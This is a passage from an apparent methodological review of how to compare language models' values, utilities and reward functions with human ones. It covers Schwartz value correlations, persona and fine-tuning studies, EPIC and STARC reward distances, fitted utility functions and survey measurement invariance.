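| | Benevolence and power | Power and achievement | Benevolence and achievement | Correlation of entries | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | −0.4 | 0.4 | −0.2 | | |
| Every correlation doubled | −0.8 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 1 | 0.35 |
| No correlations | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0.35 |
| Every correlation raised by 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.30 |

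RMSE is the same for a model that doubles every correlation and one that has none. The correlation between entries is perfect for a model that raises every correlation by the same amount, even if benevolence and achievement become positively correlated instead of negatively correlated. Both measures are therefore worth reporting.

A habit of agreeing with everything can raise correlations, because people who have it give high ratings to both values in every pair. Centring removes this effect but makes each person's scores add up to zero, so if one value is high, others must be low. With k values of equal variance, the average correlation has to be −1/(k − 1), or −0.11 for ten values. Researchers should therefore compare centred scores only with other centred scores.

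### Factors and Schwartz's circle

Factor analysis summarises a correlation matrix with a few underlying dimensions, called factors. Each value has a loading on each factor, which measures how strongly the two are related. Tucker's congruence coefficient compares the loadings x and y of two factors:

congruence = (sum of xᵢyᵢ) / √(sum of xᵢ² × sum of yᵢ²)

Tucker's congruence coefficient is the cosine similarity of the loadings, and it has the same weakness as the cosine similarity of ratings. If three values load 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on a human factor and 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 on a model's, the coefficient is 0.71 even though the order of the loadings is reversed. *From Affect to Values*, a study of values expressed in text, follows the common convention that 0.85 to 0.94 means "fairly similar" and anything above 0.95 means equal. *A Modified Tucker's Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching* describes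 such cut-offs as mostly rules of thumb.

A better approach is to find out how high the coefficient would be by chance. Korth and Tucker (1975) did this in *The Distribution of Chance Congruence Coefficients from Simulated Data* by matching random factors. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, did something similar for 37 language models. They gave the models the profiles of Lithuanian employees and had them fill in questionnaires about work. They then shuffled the labels of the items in each model's factors and recalculated the coefficient 500 times.

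On a scale of work engagement, the models' average coefficient was 0.86, but shuffling gave 0.76, and ten of the 37 models did no better than chance. On a scale of work performance, the average was 0.83, but shuffling gave only 0.37, and all 30 models with usable results beat chance. The work performance results were therefore much stronger evidence of a human-like structure, despite the lower average coefficient.

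Schwartz's theory predicts that the further apart two values are on the circle, the lower their correlation will be. Researchers test this with multidimensional scaling, which places the values on a flat map so that highly correlated values are close together. *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey* explains that the analysis can start from the theoretical circle and then move the points to fit the data. To compare two maps, researchers shift and rotate one to fit the other as closely as possible, then add up the squared distances between matching points.

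Human values don't fit the circle perfectly either. In *Values and Behavior Among Minorities in Southwest China*, only 12 of the 19 values matched the predicted order. A map of human data is therefore a fairer standard for a language model than the ideal circle.

### Value Anchoring

Rozen and colleagues compared their six models with a map based on 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups. Plain prompting gave answers that hardly varied or were inconsistent, so they also tried four kinds of persona: a name, demographic details, a short character sketch written by the model, and a "Value Anchor", which tells the model to answer as someone who holds a particular value, such as protecting nature. The table shows the range of results across models and temperatures, where 0 is a perfect match.

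| Prompt | Squared distance from the human map |
|---|---|
| Questionnaire only | 0.42 to 0.92 |
| Name | 0.12 to 0.71 |
| Demographic details | 0.15 to 0.75 |
| Character sketch | 0.22 to 0.58 |
| Value Anchor | 0.10 to 0.23 |

The models' average ranking of the values was often close to the human one (rho above 0.8) regardless of persona, so some differences appeared only in the correlations between values.

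Value Anchoring works because the anchor also affects how the models rate the other values. The models rated the anchored value highest, its neighbours on the circle nearly as high, and the values opposite it lowest. Plotted around the circle, the ratings roughly followed a sine wave.

A simplified version shows why this produces a circle. Suppose each persona rates a value by the cosine of the angle between that value and the persona's anchor. If the anchors are evenly spaced, the correlation between two values across all the personas equals the cosine of the angle between them. It is close to 1 for neighbours, 0 for values a quarter of the circle apart, and −1 for opposites.

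The result is good evidence that the models have learned which values go together. But the variety among the personas came from the researchers, who chose anchors from all around the circle, so the result doesn't show that a model would produce a realistic mix of people on its own.

### Persona prompts and fine-tuning

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber et al., 2026) tests whether a model that matches people's answers to single questions also matches the relations between those answers. It uses 193 questions from the World Values Survey and ten groups: men, women, two age groups, liberals, conservatives, Germans, Americans, Latin Americans and people from the Middle East.

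They steered Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, towards each group in two ways. They used persona prompts to have it answer as a member of the group, and they used OpinionGPT, a set of Phi-3 versions that other researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) on posts from Reddit forums such as AskAGerman. Each version answered every question 500 times.

Fine-tuning matched the distributions of answers better than persona prompts did for eight of the ten groups. The average distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.198 for fine-tuning and 0.219 for persona prompts. Persona prompts also reduced the variety of answers. The model playing a liberal answered each of 17 questions the same way all 500 times.

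To compare the relations between questions, Williams and colleagues calculated each group's average answer to each question and correlated these averages across the ten groups. They left out 18 questions whose answers have no order and so can't be averaged. They also repeated the analysis after combining the questions into 12 topics. For comparison, they shuffled the human averages to destroy any relations, and split the human respondents into random halves to see how well one half matched the other.

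| | Questions: correlation of entries | Questions: RMSE | Topics: correlation of entries | Topics: RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona prompts | 0.158 | 0.679 | 0.240 | 0.676 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.090 | 0.638 | −0.018 | 0.718 |
| Shuffled human averages | −0.004 | 0.849 | 0.001 | 0.914 |
| Two halves of the human sample | 0.999 | 0.006 | 0.997 | 0.011 |

Persona prompts reproduced the pattern of correlations better than fine-tuning did. Fine-tuning had the lower RMSE on individual questions, but its advantage there depends on the measure used. Neither method did well. The persona prompts' correlation of 0.158 means they accounted for only about 2.5 percent of the variation in the human correlations.

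These correlations are between group averages, and correlations between individuals can have the opposite sign. Suppose that in every country the people who care most about tradition care least about wealth, but that poorer countries have higher averages for both. The correlation is then negative within each country but positive across countries. Williams and colleagues had to use averages because the model answered each question separately, so no set of answers belonged to one simulated person. The near-perfect match between the two halves shows only that a different sample of respondents would give the same result, and a different choice of ten groups might change it.

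The model's size is another limitation, since a more capable model might have done better. Reversing the order of the options moved Phi-3's average answers by about a fifth of the scale, so Williams and colleagues used both orders equally often.

### Correlations that are too strong

In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) avoided group averages by giving each model the whole questionnaire in one conversation and treating each conversation as a respondent. Four small models answered 143 World Values Survey questions in English, German and Czech, and Libovický compared them with people in six countries.

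The study introduced the self-correlation distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences between two correlation matrices, which is essentially RMSE without the averaging. The published figures are comparable with each other but must have been scaled down, because the 143 diagonal entries, each equal to 1, would alone give such a matrix a norm of about 12.

Human populations were 0.64 to 0.95 from each other, and the models were mostly 1.1 to 2.1 from them. The table shows distances from the United States when the models explained their reasoning in English before each answer. The mean squared gap compares average answers. Strength is the overall size of a correlation matrix, and it was 1.66 for Americans.

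| Model | Mean squared gap | Strength of correlations | Self-correlation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.022 | 2.80 | 1.62 |
| Llama 3 | 0.059 | 1.70 | 1.29 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.062 | 1.52 | 1.25 |
| EuroLLM | 0.125 | 2.97 | 1.74 |

Mistral's average answers were as close to Americans' as Britain's are to Czechia's, but the correlations among its answers were far from the Americans'. On this measure, Mistral was hardly closer to the United States than a respondent whose answers were unrelated to each other, who would be at most 1.66 away.

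That makes Mistral's structure look worse than it is. If a and b are the strengths of the two matrices and c is their cosine similarity, then

distance² = (a − b)² + 2ab(1 − c)

The difference in strength accounts for about half of the squared distance for Mistral and almost none for Llama 3. Mistral's correlations followed a pattern fairly similar to the American one (c = 0.86) but were too strong, while Llama 3's were the right strength but followed a less similar pattern (c = 0.71). Publishing the two terms separately would show this.

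Much newer models also exaggerate how strongly opinions are correlated. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, gave models the age, education, party and other details of real American respondents. The models' opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as people's. The highest figure came from OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, the most advanced model they tested, so small model size can't be the whole explanation.

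Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, found the same problem in Europe. They built 14,000 simulated respondents from the profiles of real people in the European Social Survey and asked them 15 attitude questions. They estimated how many independent dimensions the answers had, which would be 15 if the answers were unrelated and one if a single attitude determined them all. The real people's answers had 9.7 dimensions, compared with 5.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.3 for GPT-5-mini.

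An easy way to weaken correlations is to make the model answer more randomly. Let the reliability of a question be the correlation between two answers that the same respondent gives to it at different times. Then

observed correlation = correlation between stable opinions × √(reliability of question 1 × reliability of question 2)

If both reliabilities fall from 1 to 0.5, a correlation of 0.6 becomes 0.3. Bang and colleagues found that the usual remedies, such as raising the temperature or asking for diverse views, worked mainly by lowering reliability in this way. With Qwen3.8-27B, the simulated respondents switched sides on an issue in 15 to 18 percent of repeated questions, compared with 8 percent of people's answers over ten days.

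They got better results by giving each persona lasting disagreements with its party on particular issues. When they adjusted all methods to 90 percent of human reliability, Qwen's distance from the human correlations on one survey was 1.65 with this method, compared with 2.15 for the best alternative. Two human samples were 1.10 apart. Any study that reports a distance between correlation matrices should also report reliability, because erratic answers can improve a model's score.

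### Simulating a population and advising a person

These tests measure whether simulated respondents differ from one another the way people do. That is a reasonable requirement for a model that simulates a population, but it matters much less for one that gives advice. If a model gave exactly the target population's average profile, T, on every run, its correlations would be undefined because its scores would never vary. Rozen and colleagues had this problem with Gemma 2 27B at temperature zero, where some values got the same score every time. A lack of human-like correlations therefore doesn't show that a model has the wrong priorities, or that it has none.

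A single respondent's values can still be more or less coherent. *Value-related educational goals of primary school teachers* recovered Schwartz's circle in Swiss and British samples by placing each person on a map near the values they preferred. Researchers could check whether one model's ratings fall gradually from its top value to the values on the opposite side of the circle. An irregular profile would be unusual for a person, but not necessarily bad.

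A good match also does not show that a model has values. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė fitted a purely statistical simulation to the answers of 163 employees and used it to generate answers for 100 others. The correlations among the simulated answers matched those of the full human sample as well as the best language model's did (0.81 for both), while the real answers of those 100 people scored 0.92.

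The relations between values matter for an adviser that guesses a user's values from a few facts. In Suchecki and Florès's study, the profile explained 19 percent of the variation in people's answers, but it produced 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the models' answers. Yet the models' answers correlated at less than 0.3 with those of the individuals they were imitating. An adviser that reasons this way would assume too much about a religious or conservative user's other beliefs.

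## Comparing utility and reward functions

An adviser acting on someone's behalf often has to choose between a safe option and a risky one. The right choice depends on how much better one outcome is than another, which a ranking of the outcomes doesn't show. A utility function contains that information, and it can also be used to calculate how much the person would lose if the adviser acted on different values.

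### The same ranking with different choices

Suppose a cautious agent assigns utilities of 0, 0.9 and 1 to the worst, middle and best of three outcomes, while a bold agent assigns them 0, 0.1 and 1. Both agents rank the outcomes in the same order, so any distance that compares only their rankings is zero.

Each agent now chooses between the middle outcome and a gamble with an even chance of the best or the worst. An agent with a utility function values a gamble at its expected utility, which is the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. The gamble is worth 0.5 to both agents, so the cautious agent takes the middle outcome, which it values at 0.9, and the bold agent takes the gamble.

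If each agent chose for the other, the cautious agent's expected utility would fall from 0.9 to 0.5, and the bold agent's from 0.5 to 0.1. Each would lose 0.4. This loss is called regret, and it equals the expected utility of the best available option minus that of the option chosen, both calculated with the utility function of the agent affected by the choice.

Regret depends on which options are available. If the gamble offers only an 11 percent chance of the best outcome, the bold agent still prefers it to the middle outcome (0.11 against 0.1), and that choice would lose the cautious agent 0.79 in utility. The worst-case regret over all possible pairs of gambles is 0.8.

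Choices like these also define the numbers. The cautious agent's 0.9 for the middle outcome means it is indifferent between that outcome and a gamble with a 90 percent chance of the best outcome and a 10 percent chance of the worst.

### Why utilities need normalising

Multiplying the cautious agent's utilities by 100 and adding 7 changes them to 7, 97 and 107 but doesn't change any of its choices. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) explain in *STARC* that two utility functions give the same preferences among all gambles exactly when we can turn one into the other by multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant. Utilities are therefore on what Stevens called an interval scale, where the unit and zero point are arbitrary.

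A plain Euclidean distance ignores this, so it puts the cautious agent 143 away from its own rescaled copy. It can also put agents with opposite preferences close together. For example, an agent with utilities of 0, 0.001 and 0.002 is less than 0.003 away from one with utilities of 0.002, 0.001 and 0 for the same outcomes.

Any sensible distance therefore has to normalise the utilities first. Scaling by range sets the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1. Scaling by variance subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. The choice of method can change which model is closest to a target, as in this invented example with four outcomes.

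| | Utilities | Distance, scaled by range | Distance, scaled by variance | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0, 0.1, 0.6, 1 | | | |
| Model V | 0, 0.35, 0.35, 1 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Model W | 0, 0.4, 0.9, 1 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.3 |

By Euclidean distance, V is closer when we scale by range and W is closer when we scale by variance. The result changes because W rates both middle outcomes too high, and subtracting the average removes part of that error.

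Here, regret gives the same ranking as scaling by variance. V assigns the two middle outcomes equal utility, so an agent using V might choose the one worth 0.1 under the target over the one worth 0.6. The worst mistake an agent using W could make is to accept an outcome worth 0.1 under the target when it could have had a 40 percent chance of the best one. But scaling by variance isn't always better than scaling by range. When there are only three outcomes and both functions rank them in the same order, the worst-case regret equals the difference between the two functions' utilities for the middle outcome after scaling by range.

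Range scaling can get the order wrong, but it still guarantees a limit on regret. Suppose that after scaling, a model's utility for every outcome is within ε of the target's. If the model prefers gamble q to gamble p, the target's utility for q is at least the model's minus ε, and the target's utility for p is at most the model's plus ε. Choosing q over p therefore loses at most 2ε of the target's utility. V's largest gap is 0.25, so its regret can be at most 0.5, and it reaches that limit.

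### Reward functions and EPIC

Many AI agents make a long series of choices. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, a reward function assigns a number to each step, which consists of a situation, an action and the situation that follows. The agent looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected return. The return corresponds to the utility and is the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by γ^t, where t is the number of earlier steps and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1.

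Developers often have to learn a reward function from people's choices or demonstrations, and need to know how far it is from what people want. One test is to train an agent on the learned function and watch what it does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that this test can miss serious errors. If a user prefers A to B to C, but the learned function ranks A first, then C, then B, the agent still goes to A, as the user wants. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, which the user likes least.

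Gleave and colleagues' alternative, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), compares the two reward functions directly. Its first step removes differences that can't affect which policy is best. Suppose each situation s has a number Φ(s), its potential, and a developer adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. For example, a robot might get a small bonus for each step towards its charger and a small penalty for each step away. Over a long run, these additions cancel:

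(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

The total depends only on where the robot started, so this "potential shaping" leaves the best policy unchanged. EPIC removes it by converting each reward function R to a standard form:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The average is over randomly drawn situations S and S′ and actions A. If shaping raises the potential of s′ by 1, the first term goes up by γ and the second goes down by γ, so C stays the same. The third term similarly cancels any change in the potential of s, and the last term removes any constant.

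The second step draws many steps from a "coverage distribution", a mix of situations and actions that the researcher chooses, and calculates the correlation r between the two standardised reward functions over them. The result is the Pearson distance:

EPIC distance = √((1 − r)/2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent reward functions and 1 for opposite ones. Like other correlation-based distances, it is a pseudometric, which *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes as ideal for recognising equivalent reward functions whose numerical values differ.

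On a three-by-three grid, EPIC gave a distance of 0 between a reward function and a shaped copy that looked quite different. It gave a distance of 0.27 between two functions that had the same best route when the agent moved reliably, but different best routes when the agent sometimes slipped towards a cliff. Watching an agent that never slipped would not have revealed the difference between those two functions.

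Gleave and colleagues also proved a limit on regret. Let D be the EPIC distance between reward functions A and B, and ‖R‖ the overall size of A's rewards. Let K be a number such that neither function's best policy takes any step more than K times as often as it appears in the coverage distribution. By A's measure, the regret from following B's best policy is at most

16 × K × ‖R‖ × D / (1 − γ)

This guarantees that regret approaches zero as the distance does, even in environments the researcher hasn't tested, provided the coverage is adequate. In practice, the limit is very loose. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, so no policy can earn more than 100. If K is 10 and ‖R‖ is 0.5, the limit is 8,000 × D, which is below 100 only if D is below 0.0125.

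In experiments, EPIC was more informative than the bound. The table shows some results from a simulated maze where an agent must go around a wall to reach a goal. An agent trained on the true reward had an average return of −5.2 (higher is better). The three middle columns give the distance from the true reward under different coverage distributions.

| Reward function | Random actions | Expert's actions | Mixture | Return after training |
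|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from pairwise preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

A small distance predicted a good return for the three learned functions, including in a second maze with the wall in a different place. Gleave and colleagues designed Mirage to defeat the method. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. Random exploration rarely reaches that spot and the expert almost never does, so Mirage appears very close to the true reward under both distributions, and only the mixture reveals the difference. The usefulness of a distance between reward functions therefore depends on which situations the researcher includes.

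### STARC metrics

EPIC's standard form pairs situations at random, so it includes steps that can't happen, such as jumping through a wall. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that a learned reward function's values for such steps are unreliable because its training data didn't include them. The paper introduces a rival distance, DARD, which uses the environment's actual transitions instead.

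Skalse and colleagues raise a deeper objection, that two reward functions can be very close in EPIC distance even when an agent trained on one does badly by the other. In an invented example, a farming agent receives a reward of 100 in a wet year and nothing in a dry one, plus 1 for sowing the right seed. A second reward function is identical except that it gives the 1 for sowing the wrong seed. Half of all years are wet, whatever the agent does. If the coverage distribution contains both seeds equally often, the EPIC distance is only 0.01, because nearly all the variation in reward comes from the weather. But an agent trained on the second function sows the wrong seed every year, so it gets none of the reward that its choices could have earned under the first.

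This doesn't contradict EPIC's bound, which compares the loss with the overall size of the rewards. Skalse and colleagues argue that the loss should instead be compared with the range of returns the agent could achieve, from the worst policy to the best. They prove that EPIC gives no limit on regret measured this way.

Their alternative is a family of distances called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), which have three steps:

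1. Convert each reward function to a standard form that removes potential shaping and also any difference in how an action's reward is spread over the situations that might follow, as long as the expected reward is the same.
2. Divide the result by a measure of its size, so that the unit doesn't matter.
3. Calculate the distance between the two results.

One possible standard form is

c(s, a, s′) = average over next situations S′ of [R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

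where V(s) is the expected return from s under some fixed policy, such as acting at random. This measures how much better an action is than what that policy would do on average. On the farm, the weather drops out. The first function becomes 0.5 for the right seed and −0.5 for the wrong one, and the second becomes the reverse, so they end up as far apart as possible.

A STARC distance d is zero exactly when the two functions rank all policies in the same order. For any environment with finitely many situations and actions, there are also positive constants L and U such that

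L × d ≤ worst-case regret / range of achievable returns ≤ U × d

The upper limit guarantees low regret when the distance is small, and the lower limit guarantees high regret for some pair of policies when the distance is large. Skalse and colleagues proved that any other pseudometric with both guarantees agrees with theirs up to constant factors, and they describe this as essentially a complete answer to how to compare reward functions.

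That seems slightly too strong. Even when two STARC distances match up to constant factors, they can differ on which of two models is closer, as scaling by range and by variance did for V and W. The guarantees also apply to one environment at a time. Gleave and colleagues had already noted that no distance can put a lower limit on regret in every environment, because no choice leads to regret in a world where actions have no effect. STARC gets its lower limit by fixing the environment, so a small STARC distance in one environment guarantees nothing about another. EPIC's weaker guarantee does extend to new environments.

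Skalse and colleagues tested 223 distances on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance with the same normalisation. Changing the STARC distance's normalisation raised its correlation to 0.873. One poor choice of normalisation and distance reduced the correlation for EPIC's standard form to 0.052.

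The distance is harder to measure in larger environments because researchers have to estimate it from samples. With a simulated robot arm, the estimated STARC distance between two equivalent reward functions was 0.90 instead of 0, though still well below the 1.71 for opposite ones. The estimates put the reward functions in the expected order, but their exact values meant little.

### Fitting utilities to language models

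Researchers can't read a utility function directly from a language model, so in *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) estimated one from each model's choices. They wrote 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, then asked 23 models which of two they would prefer and had them answer only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options.

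They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = F((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where F gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the model chooses x 76 percent of the time.

In this fit, the gap between two outcomes' utilities reflects how consistently a model chooses one over the other, not the risks it would accept to get it. A model that picks $11 over $10 every time would get a large gap between them, even if it would risk nothing for the extra dollar. Mazeika and colleagues therefore added gambles to the list of outcomes and checked whether each gamble's fitted utility matched the average utility of its prizes. The match was closer in more capable models, which is the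 best evidence in the study that the numbers are utilities in the full sense and not just a ranking.

Fitted utility functions also predicted the choices of more capable models better, and the largest models chose in cycles less than 1 percent of the time. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the fitting on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, with policies and the lives of different groups of people or animals as the options. On choices left out of the fit, the utilities predicted the preferred option 94.4 percent of the time on average. This result seems at odds with the cycles that Chawla and colleagues found, but predicting which option a model prefers in most choices is an easier test than theirs, which looked at exact choice probabilities.

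Another approach tries to separate mistakes from preferences. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits a single utility function to a model's choices across a range of established economic tasks, and assumes that the model sometimes picks at random. It also checks whether the fitted function agrees with the model's behavior in strategic interactions. This design is better for measuring the size of gaps between value systems, because a model that often picks at random doesn't automatically look like one with weak preferences.

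Mazeika and colleagues compared models by calculating the cosine similarity between the models' lists of utilities. More capable models were more similar to one another, and they suggest that this "utility convergence" comes from training on overlapping data. Noise in the utility estimates may explain part of the trend. Suppose the true correlation between any two models' utilities is 0.8, but the reliability of the estimates is 0.5 for weak models and 0.95 for strong ones. The observed correlation would be 0.40 between two weak models and 0.76 between two strong ones, even without any convergence. Reporting the similarity between two separate fits of the same model would let readers correct for noise and see how much of the trend remains.

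The study's comparisons with people are weaker because the people were simulated. It placed models on a political map next to American politicians, but another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, supplied the politicians' answers. The study also trained a model to bring its utilities closer to those of a citizens' assembly. Training raised the model's agreement with the assembly's majority choices from 73.2 to 90.6 percent, but the assembly consisted of six simulated citizens per question.

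### Exchange rates and framing

The study's most widely discussed result was that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. To calculate such rates, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of saving N people from each country:

utility = a × ln(N) + b

Two groups are equally valuable when their curves give the same utility. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is e^(gap in b / a), so small differences in utility can produce large exchange rates. For example, if a is 0.2, a gap in b of 0.46 gives a rate of ten to one, and a gap of 0.14 gives two to one. Both gaps are small compared with the range of the fitted utilities, which ran from about −3 to 3.

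To test robustness, Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, reworded them, added typing errors, relabelled the options and placed the questions in software logs. The utilities from the different versions were highly correlated. But when outcomes are as different as a kayak and an asteroid, the correlation can stay high even if the small gaps in utility between countries change severalfold. The checks are therefore much better evidence for the broad order of the outcomes than for any particular exchange rate.

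The wording is also ambiguous. The question asks which state of the world the model would prefer, but it doesn't state that the people in the other option will die. A model could reasonably treat the options as two pieces of news and choose the more surprising good news. That choice would be weak evidence of how it would allocate a scarce medicine.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) objected in *Randomness, Not Representation* that the hierarchy of countries depends on forcing the model to choose. They had GPT-4o compare lives from 11 countries on a scale with a neutral midpoint, and it chose "no preference" for every pair. When they removed the midpoint, a hierarchy appeared. However, they averaged ratings, whereas the original study calculated exchange rates.

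Mazeika and colleagues have a partial answer to this objection. They found that models without a clear preference often pick the same letter regardless of the order of the options, and that counting this as a 50–50 split made the utilities fit better. Their method can therefore register indifference. But Khan and colleagues also compared each pair in both orders and still found a hierarchy when they left out the midpoint. GPT-4o may have a slight preference that it doesn't state unless it has to, or the forced format may create one. Either way, a weak preference that disappears when the model can decline to choose is poor evidence for a ratio of ten to one.

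A stricter test of consistency is whether different kinds of question lead to the same utilities. If one flight is worth $50 more than another, the two should be equally attractive when the better one costs $50 more. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested this on flights, hotel rooms and apartments, and found that no single set of dollar values could reproduce a model's average answers. The models were judging what a described person would want, so the result is about their estimates of other people's preferences, not their own preferences. But it shows that a utility function that fits one type of question well may not fit another.

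### Why the guarantees do not extend to surveys

Unlike a small STARC distance, a small distance between two value profiles does not limit regret, because agents with identical profiles can make opposite choices. Suppose two agents have the target population's profile, T, which rates security 4 and power 2. A town asks each of them whether to install cameras on every street. One approves because it sees the cameras mainly as a source of security, while the other refuses because it sees them mainly as a source of power over residents. The distance between their profiles is zero, but each would regret letting the other decide.

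Before a regret bound could apply to a profile, the profile would need a rule for how far each outcome serves each value, and a rate of exchange between values. Barez and Torr (2023), in *Measuring Value Alignment*, sketch a way to score how well a rule of conduct, such as always driving slowly, serves a value such as safety, but they haven't tested it on real data. The rate of exchange is needed because ratings of 4 and 2 don't show how large a risk to security someone would accept to avoid a given increase in power.

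Utilities fitted to choices come closer because they already apply to outcomes. If a model chose according to its fitted utilities, and people's utilities for the same 500 outcomes were known, the 2ε limit would hold for any gamble over those outcomes. It would not hold for outcomes outside the list, where the model might have its own version of the Mirage reward.

The guarantees also assume that the agent pursues what the function rewards. Zhou and Ackerman told models that a good essay, translation or other piece of writing would bring about an outcome the models had ranked high or low. Judges who didn't know which was which preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, no better than chance. Telling the models to try hard improved their work, so they were capable of doing better. In these tasks, at least, the fitted utilities described which outcome a model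 would pick when asked, but not how hard it would work for that outcome.

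## Whether two human groups' scores can be compared

Utilities need normalising before a comparison because each agent's numbers have their own zero and unit. Survey ratings can have the same problem. If people in one country choose 4 where people with the same values in another country would choose 5, part of the measured distance between the two countries comes from how they use the questionnaire. Ratings avoid this problem if they have measurement invariance, which means that people with the same underlying value give the same answers on average, whichever group they belong to.

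### The factor model

Nobody can observe directly how much a person values tradition, so researchers infer it from answers to several questions. The usual model treats each answer as the sum of three parts:

answer = intercept + loading × underlying value + error

The loading is how much the answer rises when the underlying value rises by one unit. The intercept is the expected answer of someone whose value is zero, where zero is an arbitrary reference level. The error covers everything else that affects the answer.

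Suppose a question about following family customs has a loading of 0.8 in two countries, but an intercept of 3.0 in country A and 3.6 in country B, perhaps because B's translation uses a milder word. A person whose underlying value is 1 is expected to answer 3.8 in A and 4.4 in B. If the two countries have the same average value, they will still appear 0.6 apart, and a larger sample will only measure this false gap more precisely.

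Unequal loadings can hide a real difference. In the next example, every intercept is 3.0, and people in B value tradition more than people in A.

| | Average value | Loading | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 1 | 0.8 | 3.8 |
| Country B, same loading | 2 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Country B, lower loading | 2 | 0.6 | 4.2 |
| Country B, half the loading | 2 | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| Country B, still lower | 2 | 0.3 | 3.6 |

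With equal loadings the countries are 0.8 apart. The gap halves when B's loading is 0.6, vanishes at 0.4, and changes direction at 0.3.

### Levels of invariance

Psychometricians distinguish several levels of invariance, each including the ones before it. The table follows *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2022).

| Level | What the groups share | What researchers can compare |
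|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions measure which value | The broad structure, but no scores |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How the value relates to other variables, such as age |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average values |
| Strict | Also the amount of error in each answer | Average values |

Metric invariance gives the groups a common unit, and scalar invariance adds a common zero. With a common unit, researchers can compare how much a value's score rises per year of age in each country, because that calculation doesn't depend on the zero point. They can't compare average scores until they know that the zeros match too.

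Most researchers don't test for strict invariance, but *Does strict invariance matter?* (Tse, Lai and Zhang, 2023) argues that scalar invariance alone is not enough for comparing raw averages when people choose from a few ordered answers. Suppose people say yes to a question whenever their value plus their error is above zero, and everyone's value is 1. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1, 84 percent say yes. If the standard deviation is 2, only 69 percent do. Two groups with the same values can therefore differ by 15 percentage points because one answers less consistently. This problem applies to most measures of distance between populations, because they use raw averages or raw shares of answers.

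### Testing for invariance

The standard test, multi-group confirmatory factor analysis, fits the factor model to all the groups several times. The first fit lets each group have its own loadings and intercepts. The next forces the loadings to be equal across groups, and the last forces the intercepts to be equal as well. If an added restriction barely worsens the fit, researchers accept that level of invariance.

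Significance tests are too strict because in large samples they reject invariance over trivial differences. Leitgöb and colleagues describe a common alternative, which is to accept the restriction if the comparative fit index (1 for a perfect fit) falls by no more than about 0.01. This cut-off comes from simulations, and meeting it doesn't directly show how wrong a comparison of averages would be.

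Full invariance is rare in surveys, so researchers have developed several ways to compare groups without it. An invented example shows how these methods differ. Four questions measure tradition, each with a loading of 1. Country B's average answer equals country A's on three of them and is 0.6 higher on the fourth.

Partial invariance lets the odd question have a different intercept in each country and uses the other three to compare the countries. The estimated gap in values is then zero. At least two questions per value need equal loadings and intercepts across countries. Simulations have given mixed results on whether two are enough, though recent results are more favourable.

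Approximate Bayesian invariance allows every question to differ slightly between groups. The researcher might specify in advance, for instance, that differences between intercepts have a standard deviation of 0.1. In the example with three unbiased questions, this would pull the estimate towards the average gap of 0.15. The method works well when there are many small differences that cancel out. Leitgöb and colleagues advise caution when differences are large or systematic, since the three unbiased questions then look biased in the opposite direction.

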